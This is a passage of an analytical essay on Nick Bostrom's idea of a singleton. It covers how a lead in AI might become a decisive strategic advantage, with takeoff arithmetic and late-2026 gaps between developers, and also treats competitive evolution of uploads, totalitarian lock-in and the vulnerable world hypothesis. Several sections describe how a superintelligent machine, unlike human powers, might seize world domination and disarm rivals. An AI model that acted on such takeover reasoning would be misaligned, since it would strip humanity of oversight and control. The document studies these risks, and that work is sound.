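He has a good answer to the risk that copying errors would erode this desire. Error-correcting codes can make such errors extremely rare, and encryption could ensure that almost any random change to a self-replicating machine would destroy it. Learning is a harder problem, because elsewhere in the same paper he doubts that even an advanced civilisation could predict everything that growth, enhancement and experience would do to its members. He says preventing every dangerous variant might require a completely static society, but colonists who had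 to adapt to unfamiliar planets could hardly be static. Bostrom suggests that people who modify themselves could first authorise a trusted copy to reverse any change they would not have approved of. This might help, but the copy would also need to learn enough to judge the new situation.

Loyal colonists could still disagree. Suppose a basic law forbids them to take more than a fair share of any star's energy, and two colonies reach the same star with different ideas of what is fair. Both want to obey, but a ruling from Earth might take 50,000 years. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance who settles such cases, and the law would work best for problems they had foreseen.

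Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable. This is sensible, but it works only if the singleton forms before others leave. A ship with a century's head start at 1 percent of the speed of light would be one light year ahead, and a pursuer travelling twice as fast would catch it in another hundred years. But a ship travelling at almost the speed of light might never be caught. Like Carneiro's Amazonian villagers, such colonists could always move on. If enough of them left first, a singleton that included them all would probably have to come from shared values, because no ruler could reach them.

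## How a lead in AI could produce a singleton

Bostrom thinks AI could produce a singleton much faster than politics could. In *Superintelligence*, he describes how one AI project might get so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. His argument has four premises:

1. Once AI reaches roughly human ability, its capability may rise very fast.
2. During a fast rise, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in power.
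3. A large enough lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which means technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination.
4. Whoever had this advantage could use it to stop all rivals, and probably would.

Bostrom considers different speeds for AI's rise to superintelligence. If the rise took hours, days or weeks, he thinks the first project would almost certainly finish before another had started. If it took many years or decades, several projects would probably be making the transition at the same time, and none might ever have an overwhelming lead. For anything in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

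### How a few months could become decisive

Bostrom writes the speed at which a system's intelligence, *I*, improves as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *O* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system and *R* is how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Later the system does more of the work, until it contributes more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next one.

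Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.19 (2<sup>0.25</sup>) times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 (2<sup>6</sup>) times as capable.

In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort alone doubles an AI system's capability every 18 months, and the system becomes easier to improve as it gets better, so its growth speeds up. The first doubling after the crossover takes only 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. A rival six months behind would be only about 20 percent less capable than the leader at the leader's crossover. By the time the leader had improved a thousandfold, the rival would have less than four times the capability that the leader had at the crossover. Growth can't follow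 this curve for long, because the curve reaches infinity after 18 months, and Bostrom expects physical limits to slow growth before then.

He also gives a less extreme example, in which a system takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then become strongly superintelligent three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover.

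Leads of this size have been common. Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies. The gap was one month for human spaceflight, four months for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and three to five years for atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

Rivals can often catch up by copying, but Bostrom argues that this becomes harder if they fall too far behind. He compares them to a cyclist who drops so far back that the riders ahead no longer block the wind. A distant follower might not understand the leader's methods or have the equipment to use them. Even a rival who watched the leader closely might need months to switch to a better approach. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary for an online reading group, one reader objected that a government with the leader's code could simply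 run it. Another answered that the code might depend on particular hardware, and that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse. Theft would therefore shorten many leads, but perhaps not quickly enough if capability were doubling every few weeks.

### Why a machine might act where the United States did not

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have threatened to destroy the industry of any country that tried to build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

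A gentler option was for the United States to trade its nuclear monopoly for a strong international authority. It proposed a version of this in 1946, the Baruch Plan. A UN agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

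Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use such an advantage, and argues that these reasons need not apply to a machine. People and states usually value each extra gain less than the last, so a state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. But a machine that valued resources strictly in proportion to their amount would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the chance rose to 11 percent. People may also refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or hesitate because they know revolutions often turn out badly. A superintelligence might have no such rules and might predict the results better.

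Human conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 might then turn on the other 25, and 20 of those 35 on the remaining 15. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules in place. Bostrom points out that a machine would not have this problem if it were a single unified agent.

The last reason is that a nuclear war to conquer the world would have killed huge numbers of people, whereas a country with a great enough lead might disarm all others without hurting anyone. It might even persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. Bostrom doubts there would be a convincing moral objection if the country did this for everyone's benefit and set up a fair and representative world government.

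The nuclear case is weaker evidence of restraint if the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union. In the discussion of Grace's summary, a reader noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities to atomic bombs might not have crippled it. American leaders may have held back partly because their nuclear monopoly gave them less of an advantage than it seems.

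Bostrom's comparison also depends on who is in charge. A machine acting for itself might lack all these human restraints, although its designers could have given it modest goals or strict rules. If people controlled the machine, they would still have their morals and fear of one another, even if the machine made victory easier and more certain. Bostrom expects governments would try to take over any project they thought was close to superintelligence. A much larger group than the builders could then be in control, as when American voters elected the government that directed the atomic bomb project.

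A developer might also sell its AI instead of keeping it. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because they would work for different customers.

### The case for gradual change

Some critics doubt that great intelligence would bring equally great power. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help a machine take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He argues that a machine very good at the first could acquire the rest. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next instalment, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable increase in power. Davis suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant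 is to a mouse. This is a fair warning against inferring power from intelligence alone, but hacking and weapons design are much more direct routes to power than anything available to an early ape.

Robin Hanson doubts that one project would get far ahead. Grace quotes his remark that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He found that getting many details right mattered more in most large systems. If he is correct, a leader's advantage would probably consist of many small innovations. Rivals could buy, copy or rediscover these one at a time, and would have some that the leader lacked.

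In a guest contribution to the same summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread across the world, or at least across one side in a war. In his view, a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage makes up for its small size. The group will also usually want to sell or lease the technology, because technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

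A ten-thousandfold advantage takes a little over 13 doublings. A project would need a lead of about 27 years if capability doubled every two years, but only about 13 months if it doubled every month. With the 64-fold advantage in the earlier example, a project with a billion dollars could do what would otherwise take 64 billion, which is still very little compared with the world economy. But a team that started with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold advantage to reach the equivalent of 10 trillion, the same total that a billion-dollar project would reach with a ten-thousandfold advantage. At one doubling a month, this would take a lead of less than seven months. Christiano's estimate is therefore less reassuring about the largest developers today, whose budgets are far above a billion dollars.

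Another member of the group, Diego Caleiro, replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world. It might only have to overcome the main armies, or steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano answered that others would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it rob them. But he agreed that very fast changes could give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI would differ from other technologies, so he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how fast the changes would come.

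Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, disputed that a slower rise would be safe in this respect. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that the leading project could hoard its innovations and so lengthen its lead. He was responding to the view that AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together, trading or stealing technology, and coalitions forming against any frontrunner.

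Suppose that all the other projects together make 100 equally useful discoveries a year and publish them. The leader makes another 10 and keeps them secret. Each year its lead grows by 10 discoveries, or about five weeks of the others' progress, even though it does much less research than they do. The advantage disappears if its secrets leak or the others also stop publishing.

Kokotajlo supported his case with historical analogies, though he called it at best one argument among many in his introduction. In a comment on Grace's summary, he cited the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards. Others had objected that the conquerors benefited from epidemics and had many local allies. Kokotajlo thought a machine might find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. The analogy shows that a small force can win without being stronger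 than everyone else combined. It is less useful for predicting whether a coalition would form in time, because the Aztecs and Incas had no warning of the Spaniards' technology, whereas AI developers watch one another closely.

### A singleton by agreement

Even if several superintelligences emerged together, Bostrom thinks a singleton might form later. One of the rivals could make a second breakthrough and gain the decisive lead that none had before, or they could agree to unite. A reader of *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggested that a world with several powers might come under a single power within decades or centuries.

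A treaty could save the rivals from wars, arms races and a wasteful scramble for space, but they would find it hard to trust each other. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Bostrom recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans were unwilling to share even their technology for milking cows.

Superintelligent parties might jointly build a machine strong enough to enforce the treaty, which would create a singleton. Bostrom thinks they would be better than we are at making sure such a machine did what they intended. They would enter the agreement knowingly, unlike AI systems that began to coordinate without anyone planning it.

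Rival powers would still have to agree on terms. Bostrom gives the example of two people who could make a dollar together but each insist on 60 cents, so neither gets anything. A power that expected to pull ahead soon would also have a reason to wait. Agreement therefore seems most likely among powers that are about equally strong and expect to stay so. Humans would benefit only if they were parties to the agreement or if one of the parties cared about them.

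### The gap between developers in late 2026

No AI developer currently appears to be close to a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on an index that combines many tests of AI. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so 5 points equals about four months of progress. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model was roughly level with it.

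Earlier in the year, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also found it unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months. The scores don't measure power directly, and a developer might have a stronger unreleased model. But if the true gap were eight days, capability would have to double about every 14 hours to turn it into a 10,000-fold advantage. If capability doubled every month, a four-month lead would be a 16-fold advantage.

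How much these gaps matter therefore depends on whether AI is starting to speed up its own development. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) covered a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

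In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing much of the work while overall progress stays on trend if the remaining problems are getting harder. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview.

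The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the group's authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If other labs have the same speed-up, the developers' ranking may not change, but each month of lead will mean a larger gap in capability. If only one lab has it, that lab's lead in months will also grow.

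### Bostrom's views in 2025 and 2026

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work. People and governments worldwide could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argued that rivals with a stake in the result would have less reason to race or commit sabotage. In contrast, an American state project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence.

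Bostrom did not say whether one leading company would be better than several. With several, a company that refused to make a harmful product might lose the business to another. In his example with one company, governments could help it gain a big lead by subsidizing it, limiting rivals' access to advanced chips, and letting it buy competitors. These measures could bring the company close to a decisive strategic advantage. It would not head a singleton as long as its host government could shut it down, but that power might become hard to use against a company with superintelligence. Bostrom intended the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. According to a preface to the online version, he offered it for comparison with other options and not out of very high conviction.

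In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when people should launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of those already alive. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if the launch doesn't kill them. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, meaning *x* is below about 97 percent.

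Delaying the launch can lead to a better outcome if safety research reduces the risk. By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth every year, the best time to launch is after about seven years, when the risk has fallen to 10 percent. In his more detailed models, researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they have the actual system to study. He therefore often favours an approach he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

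A frontrunner could also use its lead to pause and take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up, but today's small leads leave little time for it. An internationally enforced ban could last longer, but he warns that it might become permanent or help create a global totalitarian system. He also worries that whoever controls the launch could keep putting it off. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant actor could delay indefinitely.

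In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he stressed in his introduction to the online version that it leaves out other important factors. One is the interests of future generations, which could justify a much longer wait, since those generations would lose everything in an extinction but very little from a delay of a few decades.

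## What a singleton could solve and what it could ruin

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He wants a good one mainly because some coordination problems may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. In his 2005 note, he lists arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality and harmful evolution. But a power strong enough to solve these problems could also ruin everything within its reach, with nobody outside to stop it.

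### Arms races, inequality and the race for space

Suppose two rival states each spend 5 percent of their income on weapons. Either would gain an advantage by spending 10 percent while the other stayed at 5, so both go to 10 and neither is any safer. Bostrom points out that the extra spending is a loss even if war never comes. A war fought with future weapons, such as nanotechnology-based ones, might kill everyone. A singleton could stop both states from arming.

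Bostrom uses "extreme inequality" to mean that one state, elite group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. This is an odd item on the list, because the winner might then form a singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. Ten evenly matched states, each with a 10 percent chance of winning everything, should all prefer a guaranteed tenth if they value each extra gain less than the last. A state that believes it is ahead has much less reason to agree to share.

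The worry about space comes from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models "seeds" that travel to a star, build a colony there and use its resources to launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. If a colony launches *N* seeds and only one in *A* survives the journey, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. While *N*/*A* is above 1 at the front of the wave of colonization, some colonists can get ahead by leaving a little earlier with fewer seeds. The front therefore speeds up until *N*/*A* falls to 1. Each colony there then founds only one new colony on average, and the rest of its seeds don't survive the journey.

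The race also makes tougher seeds very valuable. Suppose the danger is constant along a journey that one plain seed in a trillion survives. A seed that can travel twice as far at the same risk has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that journey (the square root of one in a trillion), so it is worth a million plain seeds.

Colonists who would rather settle and build a lasting civilisation fall behind, leaving the front to those who care mainly about staying at the front. Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire in the "cosmic commons". Bostrom says that the race would burn up the commons, which slightly overstates Hanson's result. In Hanson's model, the colonists take the resources that support rapid growth and leave many others unused. Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial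 era.

Carl Shulman argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that the race need not destroy much of value even without coordination. He imagined "Locusts", who only want to expand as fast as possible, and "Eudaimonians", who want to create happy lives. The Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast and start creating happy lives after reaching the last galaxies. Their probes would carry some extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind. This lag would eventually decide the race in an endless universe, but the expansion of space puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

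Hanson agreed in the comments that this could work for colonists with a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter doubted that they could defend what they had taken. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a different reason to doubt Hanson's result. His colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, but colonists who travelled much further at each step would need only a few generations.

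These replies make the race for space a weaker reason for a singleton than Bostrom suggests in his note, but it is still a reason, because the Locusts would take about half the universe if both groups started equal.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

Bostrom discusses harmful evolution most fully in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He uses "evolution" broadly, to cover kinds of minds, organisations and habits as well as genes. Those that spread faster than others become more common, whether or not anyone likes them.

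In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that perform particular tasks, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and therefore earn more, so standards spread.

An upload who needs arithmetic only for their accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to maintain that ability. Next they hire a professional language module to put their thoughts into words. Finally they hire an executive module, which scans their goals and manages their assets to fulfil them. Each step makes sense because the specialist does the job better. Uploads who keep deciding for themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient, and over time the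 others outcompete them.

In this scenario, uploads give up their decisions because those who don't will fall behind. Nobody seizes power, and nobody has to want the final result. Bostrom proposes a singleton as the remedy because competition is taking control away from people, whereas in his account of a lead in AI, a singleton might do so.

If the outsourcers' modules are not conscious, the society could eventually contain structures far more intelligent than anything today but nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this "in a sense" an uninhabited society. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their lives go well. In a milder scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, everyone stays conscious but does only dull, repetitive work, because those who spend time on friendship, art or games can't compete.

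Something like a whole human mind may be the most efficient unit. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. The human design may be the best one for neurons in a skull, but uploads would not have those limits.

Bostrom also considers whether art and play might survive as signals. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and people similarly use jokes, parties and expensive clothes to show their qualities. But lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches as evidence of wealth. Uploaded minds could perhaps let an auditor inspect them directly, which would take much less effort than showing their qualities through a skill such as playing the violin.

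Past progress is not very reassuring either. Bostrom argues that people have become richer because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth has been limited because many couples have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their number might double in days. He calculates that even if they colonised space in all directions at the speed of light, the rate at which they gain resources would rise only with the square of time, while unrestricted copying would increase their number exponentially. Average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to exist.

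In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI, compares this process to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer had to make protein coats, so shorter ones that copied faster took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove abilities that have stopped being useful, but Bostrom's scenario depends on which human abilities would stop being useful to an upload, and the experiment can't show that.

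### How a small difference in growth takes over

Outsourcing doesn't need to be much more productive for this to happen. Suppose outsourcers begin with 1 percent of all resources and increase them by 5 percent per period, while everyone else's grow by 3 percent. The ratio between the two groups' resources starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each period. The outsourcers own half of everything after *n* periods, where (1.05/1.03)<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239.

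| Outsourcers' share | Periods needed | Time if a period is a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 125 | 2.4 years |
| 50 percent | 239 | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 353 | 6.8 years |
| 99 percent | 478 | 9.2 years |

If a period is a year, the outsourcers take 239 years to reach half of the resources, and people have several generations to notice and respond. If uploads live and copy themselves so fast that a period is a week, it takes less than five years. For the first two years, the outsourcers would have less than a tenth of the resources and might look like a harmless minority.

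After 239 periods of growth at 3 percent, the others have about 1,170 times as much as at the start. Bostrom separates two meanings of "outcompeted". A group might lose its resources and die out, or it might survive with a shrinking share of the total. He doubts that the slower group could protect its property forever against much stronger neighbours. Even if it could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the outsourcers would have used up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who thought the outsourcers' lives were worthwhile, or who cared only about those already alive, might disagree.

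### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom thinks a society that tried to prevent outsourcers from arising would fail, because learning and new combinations of modules could produce them unexpectedly, and because some people alive today would happily outsource if they could. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove those people from the population.

Bostrom's alternative is to change the fitness function, the rule that determines how fast each type multiplies in a given environment. Laws and taxes are part of that environment. For example, a tax on large farms that pays for subsidies to small ones changes which farms survive, even though neither kind has become better at growing wheat.

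Suppose outsourcers own half of all resources, and their holdings grow by 5 percent in the next period while everyone else's grow by 3 percent. Total resources then grow by 4 percent. If a government takes one percentage point of growth from the outsourcers and gives it to the others, both groups grow by 4 percent and their shares stay at half. A complete ban on outsourcing would also protect the slower group, but everyone would then grow by only 3 percent. This is why Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban. Outsourcers can be useful to others, and he wants to stop them only from crowding out the kinds of life he values.

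People who value those kinds of life could simply pay for them, as they now pay for holidays. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

- Outsourcers might steal from the others or use their wealth to influence the law.
- People's values might change, and a few who became outsourcers in each generation could add up.
- Millions of people might want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each would leave the cost to the rest.

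Suppose only one country imposes the tax. It grows by 4 percent per period, while a rival made up entirely of outsourcers grows by 5 percent. If they start equal, the taxing country has a tenth of their combined resources after about 230 periods and a hundredth after about 480. The tax has stopped selection within the country but not between countries. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might abandon the tax long before a rival overtook it. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals to fall behind.

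### Whether only a singleton could do this

Bostrom qualifies this conclusion. He doesn't know whether evolution will lead to such outcomes unless someone intervenes, and says there is no strong reason to assume either. Even if it will, he treats what policies to adopt today as a separate question, because a singleton might increase other risks.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi argues that a world government could prevent such a future, but so might strong coordination among independent powers, or weapons and geography that greatly favoured defence.

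If competition wins whenever all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. Someone who gave a 50 percent chance that there will be no world government, a 50 percent chance that the separate powers will then fail to coordinate, and a 60 percent chance that defence will not protect them would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 15 percent or more (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). They could dismiss the danger only if they were very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

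Groups have coordinated without a ruler. In the 1970s, according to Assadi, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves. States have also cooperated to cut the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

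Cheating would probably be more tempting in Bostrom's case, because a country that secretly allowed unlimited outsourcing would keep growing stronger. But its lead would grow slowly. If it grew at 5 percent per period and the others at 4, it would be only about 10 percent ahead after ten periods. The other powers would still be far stronger if they discovered the cheating in time and acted together. A treaty could therefore work if inspections were quick compared with growth, but inspecting quickly enough would be much harder if each period lasted a week.

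The powers would also have to trust one another to keep their promises. Suppose two states agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that state 60 percent of the land, but it might then use its gains to demand the rest. Assadi discusses two possible solutions. States could deposit large sums they would lose if they broke the agreement, or they could jointly build robots to enforce it.

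Shared machines could be sabotaged. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The code had to look harmless but secretly accept fake warheads. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it analysed. A state could use such software to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping its real ones.

If defence were easier than attack, a slow-growing society could ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships to reach them. A defensive advantage could save Bostrom's slower group from extinction, but faster societies would still take everything that nobody had claimed. The slower group would avoid both losses only if it had already secured a large share, as Shulman's Eudaimonians try to do.

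These alternatives show that Bostrom's "only a singleton" claim is too strong for the near future. It is more convincing for the very long run, when one successful cheat might be enough to undo an agreement. The claim is also partly a matter of definition, since a permanent alliance that could control its members' growth would probably be a singleton. The practical question is how much power an agreement needs to work, and whether its members can still leave.

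### How a bad singleton could last

When one state adopts ruinous policies, other states limit the damage. Bostrom notes that they may overtake it or invade, that its people can emigrate, and that foreign inventions may eventually reach it. More successful societies also give its reformers an example to follow. None of this would help under a bad singleton, because no society would exist outside it.

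The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government could not emigrate, or "vote with their feet". It also warns that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about the world's. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping many different societies within it. People could then leave a badly run province, and other provinces could learn from its mistakes. But this would not correct a mistake by the agency at the top, which could impose the same policy on every province.

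The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst case, a totalitarian government of the whole world. In a 2005 summary of his argument at Econlib, he wrote that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted long. Hitler's fell within 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

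According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan found that totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed them. A regime that wants to last must therefore choose successors who will keep it totalitarian. While freer countries exist, it must also learn from them to keep up, and its future leaders may discover that life there is better. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries to compare itself with. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that it could even ban progress, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that bans only dangerous changes.

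A reader of Caplan's summary replied that the lack of outsiders would also make a dictator's job harder, because dictators justify their powers by pointing to foreign enemies. That's fair, but dictators can also invent enemies at home, as Stalin did.

At Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He feared that exaggerated warnings of other disasters might persuade people to unite the world, and that unification could be the greater threat. He also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two far below 50 percent, even if a world government already existed. Both figures are guesses, since there have been few totalitarian regimes and no world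 government to base them on. Even so, a 5 percent chance of a thousand years of tyranny would be a very large risk to take for a singleton whose benefits were small or available in other ways.

### Lock-in through advanced AI

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become practically impossible to change. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that uses Bostrom's term. Under this definition, if a singleton consists of artificial general intelligence and its values are stable, those values are locked in.

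AI could remove the weakness Caplan found in past regimes. As 80,000 Hours points out, AI systems don't die, so an oppressive government run by them would never need a successor. Assadi adds that they could preserve detailed values with error-correcting codes, copy themselves, and go back to an earlier version if their goals began to drift. Human rulers can leave behind only books and laws, which later rulers interpret in their own way.

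However, an AI's goals may not be stored in a separate file that someone can protect. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can change. If AI is similar, the goals of a system that kept learning might slowly change. Restoring an old version would undo the drift but also erase what the system had learned. If the drift were gradual, the system that checks for it might have drifted too.

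Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* counts lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century could matter more than any other. The author calls the main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and not very thorough. This is reasonable, since nobody has observed a society that stayed the same for even ten thousand years after inventing writing. Still, lock-in could be terrible for the people living under it even if it didn't last for billions of years.

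Lock-in could also preserve good institutions, and Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution requires something like it. A tax that protected the slower group would be of little use if a later government could repeal it. But a singleton stable enough to keep such a tax forever might be just as able to keep its mistakes. Unless its founders knew exactly which values to preserve, they would have to leave some way to correct it, and a future majority might use that to repeal the tax.

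Comparing a bad singleton with extinction is also difficult. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop advanced technology before the Earth became uninhabitable. A bad singleton that lasted until then could prevent any such second chance. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord classes an enforced, unrecoverable dystopia as an existential risk because later generations would lose any possibility of a good future.

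### Proposals for a limited singleton

Bostrom made a different case for global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that both help and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck.

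The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to govern itself, and people have very diverse motives. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

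One kind of black ball would let small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore thinks mass surveillance might be necessary in the extreme case.

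Other black balls would call for global governance. A weapon might give a great advantage to whichever state attacked first, or millions of people might each do a little damage that added up to a catastrophe. States could prevent terrorism within their own borders and give a world body authority only over the most dangerous technologies, so neither problem requires an agency that controls everything. But a body strong enough to stop the most powerful states, such as a nuclear treaty agency with its own army, could exceed its mandate.

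*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* leaves open whether its hypothesis is true and discusses the dangers of surveillance and world governance. It does not say that people should build such a system now. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, accepts that Bostrom gives a reason for these measures without reaching a final verdict on them. 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture institutions created to reduce global risks. They could then use a system that can find eight would-be bombers among eight billion people to find dissidents.

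Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. If a vaccine reaches the public before anyone can make the virus, far fewer people need watching. This would be safer than relying on surveillance alone, but people would have to predict which technologies are dangerous and agree to delay them.

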